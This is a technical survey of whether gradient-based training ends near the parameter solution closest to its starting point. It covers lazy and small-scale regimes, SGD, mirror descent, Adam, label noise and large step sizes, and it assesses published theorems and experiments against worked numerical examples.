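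An example with the data point (1, 2) and the label 1 shows the effect on the coefficients. Any b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Of these, (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest ℓ₂ norm and (0, 0.5) has the smallest ℓ₁ norm.

| Starting scale s | b₁ from gradient flow | b₁ at the nearest solution | Distance ratio | Endpoint gap as a share of d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.198 | 1.001 | 4.5% |
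| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 1.012 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0003 | 1.002 | 9.3% |

The distance ratio stays within about 1% of its minimum, but at s = 0.01 the first coefficient is about 20 times larger than at the nearest solution.

The disagreement is worse when two features are almost equally useful. For the data point (0.9, 1) with label 1 and s = 0.01, gradient flow ends at the coefficients (0.30, 0.73), while the nearest solution has (0.008, 0.992). The distance ratio is again only 1.012, but the gap is 48% of d. Gradient flow needs a starting scale of about 10⁻¹⁰ to bring b₁ down to 0.01, whereas the nearest solution has b₁ = 0.01 at a scale of 0.011. The smaller coefficient shrinks like s² at the nearest solution but only like s^0.2 at the gradient-flow endpoint, because sinh turns the ratio of the two features into an exponent.

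Woodworth and colleagues prove general thresholds for s. Suppose there are 10 coefficients and the smallest ℓ₁ norm of any perfect fit is 1. Then any s below about 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ guarantees an ℓ₁ norm within 10% of this minimum. If the smallest ℓ₂ norm is 1, an s of 6.8 guarantees a squared ℓ₂ norm within 10% of its minimum. The first threshold is sufficient but may not be necessary. However, they also prove that Q resembles the ℓ₁ norm for all coefficient vectors at once only if s is exponentially small in the inverse of the allowed error.

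The general guarantee for nonlinear models is too loose to show any of this. In the example with the data point (1, 2), the length of J is √40 · s at the start and never falls below that during training. At s = 0.01, the resulting bound on the distance moved is 15.8, but the actual distance is 0.70. As s goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity, while the distance ratio tends to 1.

### Greater depth

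Replacing the squares by higher powers, bᵢ = w₊,ᵢᴰ − w₋,ᵢᴰ, gives a model that behaves like a network of depth D. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, at every depth, gradient flow still tends to the smallest ℓ₂ norm for large s and to the smallest ℓ₁ norm for small s. How small s has to be depends on the depth, and from D = 3 on, a polynomially small scale is enough. With the data point (0.9, 1), depth 3 brings b₁ down to 0.01 at s ≈ 0.027, whereas depth 2 needed s = 10⁻¹⁰. Training starts more slowly at depth 3, because the time the weights need to leave the neighbourhood of zero grows like 1/s, compared with log(1/s) at depth 2.

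In the limit of small s, the nearest solution and the gradient-flow endpoint agree at depth 2 but can disagree at greater depth. The smallest weights that produce a coefficient bᵢ have squared length |bᵢ|^(2/D), so when D > 2 the solution nearest to the origin minimises the sum of these powers instead of the ℓ₁ norm.

Take D = 3 and two data points, (1, −1, 0) with label 0 and (5, 0, 2) with label 5. Both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) fit the data perfectly. The first has the smallest ℓ₁ norm, 2 compared with 2.5, so gradient flow from a tiny start ends there. The second has a shorter weight vector, with length 1.357 compared with 1.414, so it is the nearest solution. The distance ratio tends to 1.04, while the gap between the two weight vectors is 1.44 times d.

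### Width and scale together

Woodworth and colleagues also studied a model of variable width k, in which the coefficients form a matrix UVᵀ and U and V have k columns each. If the entries of U and V start as independent normal numbers with standard deviation s, the entries of UVᵀ are of order s²√k, because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ, which also influence training, are sums of squares, which do not cancel, so they are of order s²k.

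The regime depends on s²k. If s²k goes to infinity as k grows, the model becomes lazy, and if it goes to zero, the model approaches its small-scale limit. With k = 10,000 columns and s = 0.03, s²k is 9, even though the entries of the starting product are only about 0.09. With s = 0.001, s²k is 0.01. For data matrices that commute, Woodworth and colleagues proved that the endpoint minimises a version of Q in the intermediate range too. They found the same pattern in experiments on filling in the missing entries of a matrix, where the data matrices do not commute.

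Experiments with deep ReLU networks suggest that standard starting weights put them near the edge of the lazy regime. If so, neither limit describes these networks exactly.

### Rescaling the parameters

Euclidean distance in parameter space depends on how the model is parameterised. In linear regression with the prediction a + 2b and the label 1, gradient descent from zero ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. If we write b as 10c and train a and c instead, the model can still make the same predictions, but gradient descent ends at a = 0.0025 and b = 0.499, the nearest solution in the new parameters. A change in c has ten times the effect on the prediction as the same change in b did, so training relies on it more. A ReLU unit can be rescaled in a similar way without changing the formula, because multiplying its input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 doesn't change its predictions.

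The relative sizes of the starting weights act as a rescaling of this kind. Suppose the weights for coefficient i in the model of Woodworth and colleagues start at s·uᵢ for some positive numbers uᵢ. For large s, gradient flow minimises Σᵢ bᵢ²/uᵢ², which penalises coefficients with larger starting weights less. With the data point (1, 2), the label 1 and equal uᵢ, the result is (0.2, 0.4). If u₁ is ten times u₂, it is (0.96, 0.02). As s shrinks, the effect of the uᵢ vanishes and the result approaches (0, 0.5) in both cases.

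## Stochastic gradients, mirror descent, Adam and large steps

Changing the algorithm can change which solution counts as nearest, just as rescaling the parameters can. Mirror descent keeps a non-Euclidean distance from the starting point small. For Adam, no distance chosen before training describes the endpoint in general.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one data point i at random for each step and moves the parameters by −ηrᵢJᵢ, where Jᵢ is row i of the Jacobian. In linear regression, SGD still ends at the nearest solution if it reaches zero loss. In a nonlinear model, the parameters have to stay in the ball where the bounds on J hold. Randomness makes this harder to prove, because a step that corrects one prediction can worsen others and increase the misfit.

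Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that SGD stays in the ball with high probability. They choose a number ν ≥ 3, take a ball of radius ν‖r₀‖/α around θ₀, and assume the same bounds on J as for gradient descent. They also assume that no row of J is longer than B. With bounded variation, the step size can be at most

η ≤ α²/(νβ²B²),

and with smooth variation the denominator also contains the term νβBL‖r₀‖. Then, with probability at least

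1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p),

SGD never leaves the ball. On these runs, each step multiplies the expected squared misfit by at most 1 − ηα²/(2n). The endpoint is a solution inside the ball, so the distance ratio is at most νβ/α.

The factor (β/α)^(1/p) is close to 1 in large models. For β/α = 100 and 1,000 parameters it is 1.005, so the probability is about 1 − 4/ν. The theorem guarantees nothing for ν ≤ 4, and a probability of 90% requires ν = 40. The guaranteed speed also depends on ν. With 1,000 data points, α = β = B = 1 and ν = 40, about 80,000 steps, or 80 passes through the data, are enough to cut the expected squared misfit by a factor of e. Gradient descent with the convenient constants needs 4 passes.

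The proof for gradient descent uses the fact that the misfit plus a multiple of the distance travelled never rises. For SGD, the natural substitute is a supermartingale, a potential that never rises on average. If the potential is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C.

The obvious candidate, the misfit plus a multiple of the distance from θ₀, can rise on average when the parameters are near θ₀. Far from θ₀, the sideways parts of the random steps mostly cancel, so the expected distance grows by at most about the length of the average step. At θ₀, every step adds its full length, so the expected distance grows by the average length of a step. This can be √n times the length of the average step, and the expected fall in the misfit is too small to make up for it.

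Oymak and Soltanolkotabi solve the problem by measuring distance from many anchor points around θ₀. There are at least √n·β/α anchors, and no two are closer together than ‖r₀‖/α. The parameters can be near at most one anchor at a time, so the unfavourable case has little effect on the average. The new potential is

12‖r‖ + α · (average distance to the anchors).

The factor (β/α)^(1/p) in the theorem comes from making the region around θ₀ large enough to hold all the anchors.

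The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that a run leaving the region must have a large misfit. A run can also leave by moving too far while its misfit is small. The same potential covers this case with a worse constant. For large p, the probability of leaving is then at most about 28/(ν − 2.5) instead of 4/ν, so a 90% probability of staying takes ν ≈ 280. The theorem keeps its form, but the ball has to be about seven times wider.

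### Mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces Euclidean distance with another measure of closeness. It uses a potential ψ, a differentiable and strictly convex function of the parameters, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(θ) instead of θ:

∇ψ(θ_{τ+1}) = ∇ψ(θ_τ) − η∇L(θ_τ).

Strict convexity means that each value of ∇ψ belongs to only one θ, so the update is well defined. The corresponding measure of closeness is the Bregman divergence,

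D_ψ(θ′, θ) = ψ(θ′) − ψ(θ) − ⟨∇ψ(θ), θ′ − θ⟩,

the amount by which ψ at θ′ exceeds its linear approximation from θ. It is zero when the two points coincide and positive otherwise, but it is generally not symmetric. If ψ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², then ∇ψ(θ) = θ, mirror descent is gradient descent, and the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance.

In linear regression, mirror descent that reaches zero loss ends at the solution with the smallest divergence from the start. The proof follows the one for gradient descent. Each update changes ∇ψ(θ) by a combination of data rows, so ∇ψ(θ∞) − ∇ψ(θ₀) = Xᵀc for some vector c. For any solution θ′, expanding the definitions gives

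D_ψ(θ′, θ₀) = D_ψ(θ′, θ∞) + D_ψ(θ∞, θ₀) + ⟨∇ψ(θ∞) − ∇ψ(θ₀), θ′ − θ∞⟩.

The last term equals ⟨c, X(θ′ − θ∞)⟩, which is zero because θ′ and θ∞ both fit the data. The remaining terms form a version of the Pythagorean theorem for divergences, so every other solution has a larger divergence from θ₀ than θ∞ does.

If training starts at the minimum of ψ, it ends at the solution with the smallest ψ. The endpoints below are for the data point (1, 2) with label 1, a start at zero and the potential (1/q)(|a|^q + |b|^q).

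| Exponent q | Endpoint (a, b) | Euclidean distance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | (0.0005, 0.4998) | 1.12 |
| 2 (gradient descent) | (0.200, 0.400) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.261, 0.369) | 1.01 |
| 10 | (0.316, 0.342) | 1.04 |

An exponent near 1 favours solutions with many parameters near zero, and a large exponent favours parameters of similar size.

In the difference-of-squares model of Woodworth and colleagues, gradient flow on the weights amounts to mirror descent on the coefficients b, with potential Q and infinitely small steps, because ∇Q(b) changes at the rate −4∇L(b). The endpoint therefore minimises Q among the perfect fits.

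The best potential for prediction depends on the distribution of the true parameters, which is usually unknown. For normally distributed inputs, Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, derive a lower bound on the prediction error of perfect fits that minimise a convex potential. Under some conditions, they construct a potential that reaches this bound.

### An identity for every step

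Azizan and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, used an exact identity to prove convergence in linear models, and Azizan and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear ones. Let ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ² be the loss on data point i, and suppose a step on that point moves θ to θ⁺. Then for every solution θ′,

D_ψ(θ′, θ) = D_ψ(θ′, θ⁺) + D_{ψ−ηℓᵢ}(θ⁺, θ) + ηℓᵢ(θ⁺) + ηD_{ℓᵢ}(θ′, θ).

The subscripts ψ − ηℓᵢ and ℓᵢ mean that these functions replace ψ in the definition of the divergence. The identity follows from expanding D_ψ(θ′, θ) as in the proof for linear models, with θ⁺ as the middle point, then substituting the update and using ℓᵢ(θ′) = 0.

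The left side is the divergence to θ′ before the step, and the first term on the right is the divergence after it. If the other three terms are nonnegative, the step does not move the parameters farther from θ′. The second term is nonnegative if the step is small enough that ψ − ηℓᵢ is convex, which for SGD on linear regression means η ≤ 1/‖xᵢ‖². The third is nonnegative because it is a loss, and the fourth is nonnegative if ℓᵢ is convex.

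In linear regression, therefore, no step increases the divergence to any solution, whatever the order of the data points. Summing the identity over all steps shows that the sum of the losses is finite. The losses must therefore tend to zero, so if training keeps returning to every data point, it fits them all. Unlike Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for SGD, this argument does not use probability.

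For a nonlinear model, the fourth term can be negative, so Azizan and colleagues assume that it is not. Their Assumption 1 requires a solution w for which the region D_ψ(w, θ) ≤ ε contains θ₀, and D_{ℓᵢ}(w, θ) ≥ 0 for every θ in that region and every data point i. They prove that, under this assumption and with a small enough fixed step size, stochastic mirror descent stays in the region and converges to a perfect fit.

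A second theorem compares the endpoint with θ\*, now the solution with the smallest divergence from θ₀. If the predictions also have bounded first and second derivatives, both D_ψ(θ∞, θ₀) − D_ψ(θ\*, θ₀) and D_ψ(θ\*, θ∞) are o(ε), so they become negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. For gradient descent, ε is half a squared distance. If the start is within a distance of order d of a solution, the distance between θ∞ and θ\* therefore becomes negligible compared with d as d shrinks.

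The proof isolates the part of the identity that depends on the choice of solution. Let eᵢ(θ′, θ) be the error in predicting fᵢ(θ′) with the linear approximation at θ. For squared loss,

D_{ℓᵢ}(θ′, θ) = rᵢ(½rᵢ + eᵢ),

where rᵢ is the error at θ. Summing the identity once for θ∞ and once for θ\*, then subtracting, leaves

D_ψ(θ∞, θ₀) − D_ψ(θ\*, θ₀) + D_ψ(θ\*, θ∞) = η Σ rᵢ(eᵢ(θ∞, θ_τ) − eᵢ(θ\*, θ_τ)),

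where the sum runs over the steps τ and i is the data point used at each. Since θ\* has the smallest divergence from the start, the first two terms on the left together are not negative. The third is not negative either, so a small right side forces θ∞ and θ\* together.

For gradient flow under the usual bounds on J, the linearisation errors are of order d² and the accumulated residuals are of order d. The right side is then of order d³, which bounds the gap at order d^1.5. This is weaker than the d² bound that holds for gradient flow near a smooth S, but the identity applies to any potential and to steps on single data points.

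### Assumption 1 fails near a curved solution set

Assumption 1 excludes more than it seems to. In the product model with prediction ab and label 1, take w = (1, 1) and θ = (1.2, 0.84). The prediction at θ is 1.008, so the error is 0.008. The linear approximation at θ predicts 1.032 for w, where the true value is 1, so e = −0.032. The required quantity is

0.008 · (0.004 − 0.032) = −0.000224,

which is negative. Gradient flow from θ moves away from w, and the distance between them rises from 0.2561 to 0.2565.

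Making the region smaller does not help, because every region around (1, 1) contains points where r(½r + e) is negative, whichever potential defines the region. At any other solution near (1, 1), e is negative and the residual r is zero. Just outside the curve near such a solution, r is positive but much smaller than |e|, so this product is negative.

The same argument applies to any smooth prediction fᵢ with a nonzero gradient. Close to another solution of fᵢ(θ) = yᵢ, the residual takes both signs while eᵢ hardly changes, so Assumption 1 can hold only if eᵢ is zero at that solution. The tangent plane at each such solution must then pass through w. A smooth surface whose tangent planes near w all pass through w is flat, so Assumption 1 requires each data point's solutions to form a flat set near w.

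Some nonlinear models meet this requirement. For the prediction b/a with label 1 and w = (1, 1), the required quantity is r²(1/a − ½), which is nonnegative for all a between 0 and 2. Generalised linear models also meet the requirement where the slope of φ varies by less than a factor of two, but networks with curved solution sets do not.

In the 2021 journal version, Azizan and colleagues still required the assumption at every point of the region, but they now required ψ − ηℓᵢ to be convex only inside the region. They also argued that a suitable neighbourhood always exists because w minimises every ℓᵢ. The product model is a counterexample, since (1, 1) minimises the loss but has no suitable neighbourhood.

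Much of the theory still holds because the proofs use the inequality only at the points that training visits. If some solution w satisfies D_{ℓᵢ}(w, θ_τ) ≥ 0 at every step for the data point in use, training still converges to a perfect fit and the comparison with θ\* still applies, though nobody can check this condition before training.

For gradient flow, the constants in the general guarantee give a checkable condition. With w = θ∞, the remaining path is at most ‖r‖/α long, so the vector of linearisation errors has length at most L‖r‖²/(2α²), where L is the smooth-variation constant. The sum of rᵢ(½rᵢ + eᵢ) over all data points is therefore non-negative if L‖r₀‖ ≤ α². From the start (3, 0) in the product model, L‖r₀‖ is 1 and α² is 6.9, so the condition holds. This choice of w assumes that training converges, which the theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi can establish. With SGD, the inequality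 can fail for a data point whose prediction is almost right while others are far off.

Azizan and colleagues justify the other part of the assumption, that θ₀ is close to S, by counting parameters. The squared distance to S is approximately r₀ᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r₀. If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ grows in proportion to p, this is of order n/p, which is small for very large models. Whether the eigenvalue grows this way depends on how the network is scaled. In the network that Du and colleagues studied, JJᵀ tends to a fixed matrix as the width grows, so the distance does not shrink. The solution set instead becomes closer to flat over that distance, because J changes less.

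### Adam and other adaptive methods

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam give each parameter its own step size. AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's squared values so far. RMSProp and Adam replace the sum with a decaying average, and Adam also averages the gradients themselves.

In the earlier example with one data point, input (1, 2), label 1 and a start at zero, the gradient is always r · (1, 2), so its second coordinate is twice as large as its first at every step. The divisor for the second coordinate is also twice as large, so both parameters move by the same amount if we ignore the tiny constant that these methods add to the divisor. The updates point along (1, 1), which is not a multiple of the data row (1, 2). Training ends at (1/3, 1/3) instead of (0.2, 0.4), with a distance ratio of 1.05 and a gap of 33% of d. This endpoint is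 the solution whose largest parameter is smallest, and it is also the limit of the mirror-descent endpoints as q grows.

With more features the difference can be large. Suppose the first of 1,001 features has the value 1, the others have the value 0.001, and the label is 1. Gradient descent changes almost only the first parameter and moves a distance of about 1. An adaptive method raises all 1,001 parameters to 0.5 and moves a distance of 15.8. For a single data point, the ratio of the two distances is below √p but approaches it as the small features shrink.

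Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, showed that adaptive methods often find very different solutions from gradient descent on simple over-parameterised problems. In one classification problem they constructed, gradient descent and SGD classify all new examples correctly, while the error rates of AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam come arbitrarily close to one half.

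In linear regression, a method that divides the whole gradient by a single number keeps its updates in the span of the data rows, so if it reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution nearest its starting point. If the divisors differ between coordinates but stay fixed during training, the method is mirror descent with a quadratic potential. The solution it reaches is the nearest one in a distance that weights each coordinate by its divisor.

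Adam's divisors depend on the gradients that occur during training. Once training is over, one can always find a weighted distance in which the endpoint was nearest. For the endpoint (1/3, 1/3), this distance is the square root of a² + 2b². The weights here come from the input (1, 2), and with several data points they can also depend on the order in which training corrects the errors. The proof for mirror descent therefore cannot be used to predict where Adam will end.

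If the constant in Adam's divisor is much larger than the typical gradient, the division scales every coordinate almost equally, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, whose steps stay in the span. If the constant is tiny, Adam behaves as in the example until the gradients become comparably small.

In linear regression, we can turn any perfect fit θ∞ after training into the one nearest θ₀ by projecting θ∞ − θ₀ onto the span of the data rows and adding the result to θ₀. The projection removes only the null-space part of θ∞ − θ₀, so the training predictions don't change. In the example, projecting (1/3, 1/3) onto the direction (1, 2) gives (0.2, 0.4).

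### Noise that persists after a perfect fit

SGD's randomness disappears once every prediction is right, because each step has the error rᵢ as a factor. SGD on fixed labels therefore stops when it reaches S. If the noise persists, the parameters can keep moving along S while the loss stays close to zero.

Suppose the product model starts at a solution and every step uses a slightly wrong label, 1 + δ or 1 − δ with equal probability. Write z for η times the prediction minus this noisy label. The step changes a to a − zb and b to b − za, and therefore

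a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − z²).

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but with noisy labels each gradient descent step multiplies it by about 1 − η²δ² on average, whatever the sign of the errors. The parameters therefore drift along the curve ab = 1 towards (1, 1), where a² − b² is zero.

The drift is slow. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a run that has reached the endpoint of gradient flow from (3, 0), about (3.02, 0.33), takes about 670,000 steps to halve a² − b², which brings it near (2.17, 0.46). Over those steps, the prediction typically stays within about 0.02 of the true label. Parameters near (1, 1) are 6.7 times as far from (3, 0) as the nearest solution is.

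To describe such drift, Li and colleagues developed their theory of the map from start to endpoint. They proved that over about 1/η² steps, label noise moves the parameters along S, reducing the sum of the loss's curvatures. In the product model this sum is a² + b², which is smallest on the curve at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They also showed that, in the difference-of-squares model, label noise lets SGD recover a sparse solution even from large starting weights, from which gradient flow would end near the fit with the smallest ℓ₂ norm.

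In linear regression, label noise causes no drift along S. Each step is still a multiple of a data row, so the parameters fluctuate around the nearest solution but never move in a null-space direction.

### Steps too large for the nearest solution

Near a solution, a gradient step with step size η multiplies a small displacement in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If η is larger than 2/λ, the displacement grows and changes sign at each step. Gradient descent then can't converge to that solution except from exceptional starting points, though it may converge to another with lower curvature.

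In the product model, the curvature at a solution is a² + b². The nearest solution to (3, 0), about (3.036, 0.329), has a curvature of 9.32, so gradient descent can settle there only for η below 0.2145. The solution (1, 1) has a curvature of 2 and allows η up to 1. Gradient descent without noise, started from (3, 0), ends at the following points.

| Step size η | Endpoint | Curvature there | Largest stable curvature, 2/η | Distance ratio |
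| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | (3.018, 0.331) | 9.22 | – | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | (3.003, 0.333) | 9.13 | 20 | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | (2.874, 0.348) | 8.38 | 10 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | (2.339, 0.428) | 5.65 | 8 | 2.38 |
| 0.4 | (−0.932, −1.074) | 2.02 | 5 | 12.3 |

At η = 0.25 the nearest solution is unstable. The prediction overshoots the label in both directions, and each overshoot shrinks a² − b² until the curvature is low enough for the parameters to settle. At η = 0.4 the early steps are so large that training ends on the other branch of the hyperbola, twelve times as far from the starting point as the nearest solution.

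The endpoint shifts even at η = 0.2, where the nearest solution is still stable. The formula from the noisy run applies here too, with z = ηr, so every step with a nonzero error reduces |a² − b²| slightly. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee doesn't cover these runs, because at this start it allows only step sizes below about 0.09.

Large steps can't favour one solution over another in linear regression, because the matrix of second derivatives is XᵀX everywhere, so all solutions are stable at the same step sizes. The solutions of a generalised linear model with a strictly increasing φ also have the same curvatures, because they have the same inner products ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ and therefore the same Jacobian. In both models, a large step can prevent training from converging, but a run that reaches zero loss still ends at the nearest solution.

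## What has been measured in trained networks, and what closeness says about new data

Several groups have measured how far training moves a network's weights. Showing that training ended near the nearest solution also requires an estimate of how far that solution is from the starting weights, which most experiments lack.

### Misfit against distance

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained LeNet, a small image classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on MNIST with squared loss. They used 500 images in one experiment and 5,000 in another, and ran each 20 times with new random weights and newly chosen random images. During training they recorded the misfit as a fraction of its starting value, and the distance each layer had moved as a fraction of the length of its starting weight vector.

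With 500 images, the misfit in every layer's plot fell almost linearly with distance until about 0.2 of the initial misfit remained. The curves then began to flatten, so each further reduction took more movement. With 5,000 images they flattened earlier, when about 0.4 remained. By the time 0.2 remained, the output layer had moved 0.25 of its starting length with 500 images and 0.5 with 5,000. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi attribute the flattening to a worsening condition number of J. The difference between the experiments agrees with their theorem, under which more data worsen the condition number and enlarge the region that training may need to cross.

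These runs used Adam, which the theorem does not cover and which can miss the nearest solution even in linear regression. They also stopped after 1,000 steps. With 500 images, about 5% of the misfit remained, so the networks had not reached a global optimum, although they had classified every training image correctly since about step 200.

The shape of the curve is a poor guide to how close the endpoint is to the nearest solution. In a linear regression with perpendicular inputs of lengths 10 and 1, labels 10 and 1, and a start at zero, gradient flow reduces the misfit from 10 to about 1 in the first unit of distance, then needs another 0.41 to remove the rest. The curve flattens sharply, yet the endpoint is exactly the nearest solution. In the two-parameter model that showed the bound β/α to be tight, the misfit falls along a straight line, but the run ends almost ten times as far from its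 start as the nearest solution.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also tested a model that their theory does cover, with plain gradient descent. It predicts ⟨X, ΘΘᵀ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, where X is a 100-by-100 input matrix and Θ is a 100-by-4 matrix, so the model has 400 parameters. They had proved that, for random inputs and a start of suitable scale, gradient descent very probably reaches zero loss if the number of data points is below some constant fraction of the number of parameters. They trained on 25, 50, 100 and 200 data points with random labels of ±1. The misfit again fell almost in a straight line, and the distance moved grew steadily with the number of data points. With 200 points the runs differed more from one another, especially near zero misfit. They did not report the distance to the nearest solution, so the experiment does not measure the distance ratio.

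### Distances between many starts and endpoints

Azizan and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 2 million weights on MNIST from six random starts, and ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 from eight. From each start they ran stochastic mirror descent with four potentials, based on the ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and ℓ₁₀ norms. The ℓ₂ version is ordinary SGD, and the ℓ₁ version used an exponent slightly above 1. To compare the endpoints, they measured the divergence from each start to every endpoint.

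In each case, the endpoint closest to a start was the one the matching algorithm had reached from that start. For SGD on ResNet-18, the divergence from a start to its own endpoint was between 560 and 610, compared with about 2,800 to the endpoints of the other seven runs. Azizan and colleagues call the results exactly consistent with the hypothesis that training finds the closest solution.

But SGD could have produced these numbers without coming anywhere near the nearest solution. Each starting weight was an independent normal number with variance 0.0001, so two starts are already about 2 · 11,000,000 · 0.0001 = 2,200 apart in squared distance. In so many dimensions, the path of one run is almost perpendicular to the difference between two random starts. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from one start to another run's endpoint is then about 2,200 + 600 = 2,800. (The published figures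 match squared distances without the factor of ½ in the divergence.)

The MNIST runs show the same pattern. One SGD run moved 77 from its start, compared with about 60 for the others, and its endpoint was also about 15 further from all the other starts.

The comparison therefore gives the same result for any runs that move about equally far in unrelated directions, however far they move. If the nearest solution to some ResNet-18 start were at a squared distance of 6 instead of 600, the distance ratio would be 10 and the results would look the same. The comparison does rule out that training erases the starting point. With a ridge penalty in linear regression, for example, every run would end at the same place, so no start would be closer to its own endpoint than to the others.

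The comparison between potentials is less trivial, because all four runs began from the same ResNet-18 start. The squared Euclidean distance from the start to the end of training was 562 for SGD, 1,240 for the ℓ₃ version, 3,150 for ℓ₁ and 6,890 for ℓ₁₀. This is evidence that the potential influences where training ends, but the comparison only requires SGD to end closer in Euclidean distance than three algorithms that favour other distances.

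The experiments also differ from the theory in their loss. Azizan and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and stopped at 100% training accuracy. Cross-entropy is positive for all finite weights, so no zero-loss solution exists. The weights that classify every image correctly form a region with interior points, and where a run stops inside that region depends partly on the step size.

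### Searching for the nearest solution directly

A proper test would look for the nearest solution and compare it with the endpoint. One way is to repeat the linear-regression formula with an updated Jacobian:

θ_{k+1} = θ₀ + J_k⁺ (y − f(θ_k) + J_k(θ_k − θ₀)),

where J_k is the Jacobian at θ_k and J_k⁺ its pseudo-inverse. If this sequence converges to a point where J has full rank, that point fits every label, and its difference from θ₀ is a combination of the rows of J there. The nearest solution must satisfy both conditions. In the product model started at (3, 0), the first step gives (3, 0.333) and the second gives (3.037, 0.329), which is within 0.001 of the nearest solution.

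Such a search can fail to converge or end at a solution that is only locally nearest. But if it finds a perfect fit closer to the start than the endpoint of training is, then training missed the nearest one, and the two distances give a lower bound on the distance ratio. For 500 MNIST images with ten outputs each, the search involves a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, which an ordinary computer can handle. For all of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 500,000 rows, so the search would need an iterative solver.

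There may be no published test of this kind for a standard deep network. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a small network whose solutions have a known form. The network averages the squares of its hidden units' inputs and learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same type from a stream of random inputs, each used once. Rotating the hidden weight vectors into one another doesn't change any prediction, so the zero-error solutions form a continuous surface.

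Let ρ₀ be the matrix of inner products between the starting weight vectors and the teacher's, divided by the input dimension. Bocchi and colleagues showed that the nearest solution depends only on

ρ₀(ρ₀ᵀρ₀)^(−1/2),

and that this matrix, recomputed during training, stays constant when the learning rate is small. Training therefore ends at the nearest solution. They confirmed this numerically for six hidden units and a teacher with three, using equations for the limit of infinite input dimension that closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs. A run from the chosen start converged to the predicted point, and runs from other starts reached zero error elsewhere.

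The distance ratio would have been useless in this test. Random starting vectors are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's vectors, so even the farthest zero-error solution is only about 2% farther from the start than the nearest.

The result also depends on how training starts. Bocchi and colleagues state it for arbitrary starting weights, but their equations assume that the hidden weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Suppose there are two hidden units, one twice as long as the other, and a teacher with one unit as long as the shorter one. If both hidden units have the same small inner product with the teacher, the nearest solution makes the two units equal. According to the same equations, training first brings the units to the same length, which halves the longer unit's inner product relative to the other's. The unit that started shorter then ends up twice as long as the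 other. The endpoint gap is 17% of d, although the distance ratio is almost exactly 1.

There is recent evidence against closeness in ReLU networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) studies the setting of Boursier and colleagues, with orthogonal inputs and tiny starting weights. In this setting, the solution nearest the start has the smallest norm. The paper cites a 2025 proof that, with n data points and fewer than about 2ⁿ units, gradient flow with high probability does not approach that solution as the starting weights shrink to zero.

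### When a short distance predicts well

In most models, predictions on new data depend on which zero-error solution training finds. The quadratic network is an exception because all its zero-error solutions make identical predictions.

The best theoretical support for a link between distance and prediction is Arora and colleagues' bound for very wide ReLU networks. It limits the error on new inputs to roughly D√(2/n), where D is the distance from the start to the nearest perfect fit and n is the number of data points. With 10,000 data points, the bound is 0.04 if the labels are a linear function of the inputs with a coefficient vector of length 1. For random ±1 labels it is at least 2, which guarantees nothing better than guessing.

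The proof treats all networks within a given distance of the start as one class of limited flexibility, so it applies to every fit at that distance. A run that ended twice as far away would have a bound about twice as large. A bounded distance ratio is enough for this result, whatever the endpoint gap. The bound does not imply that the closer of two perfect fits predicts better.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier gets a share q of new cases wrong. A model that fits its training data perfectly then has zero training error but an error of at least q on new data. No theorem can show that these two errors differ by less than q, however near the model is to its starting point. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that how simple a single model is depends on how it is described. Euclidean distance has the same problem, since rescaling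 a parameter can change which solution is nearest.

### When the nearest fit predicts badly

Sparse regression shows that the closest solution can predict new data badly. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters, 10 of them nonzero, and 200 data points with random normal inputs and no noise. Gradient descent from zero ends at the projection of the true parameters onto the span of the data rows, which retains on average 200/10,000 = 2% of their squared length. The other 98% is prediction error. Reducing the error to 10% with gradient descent would take 9,000 data points.

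The perfect fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm needs far fewer data points to equal the true parameters. By a standard result in compressed sensing, about 150 random points are enough in this example, with high probability. The true parameters are about seven times as far from zero as the perfect fit to the 200 points that is nearest to zero. Training a factorised version of the model from small weights favours fits with a small ℓ₁ norm, according to *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025).

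Noise can reverse this advantage. Varma and Hassibi calculated the prediction error of perfect fits that minimise different potentials, for normally distributed inputs and large models. In one case, 30% of the true coefficients were nonzero and the noise-free labels had a standard deviation of 1. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the ℓ₁ fit beat the ℓ₂ fit for some ratios of data to parameters. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.7, the ℓ₁ fit was much worse, and the ℓ₂ fit came close to the best error that any potential of the type they studied can achieve. A perfect fit must reproduce the noise as well as the signal, and a strong preference for sparse solutions can amplify that noise.

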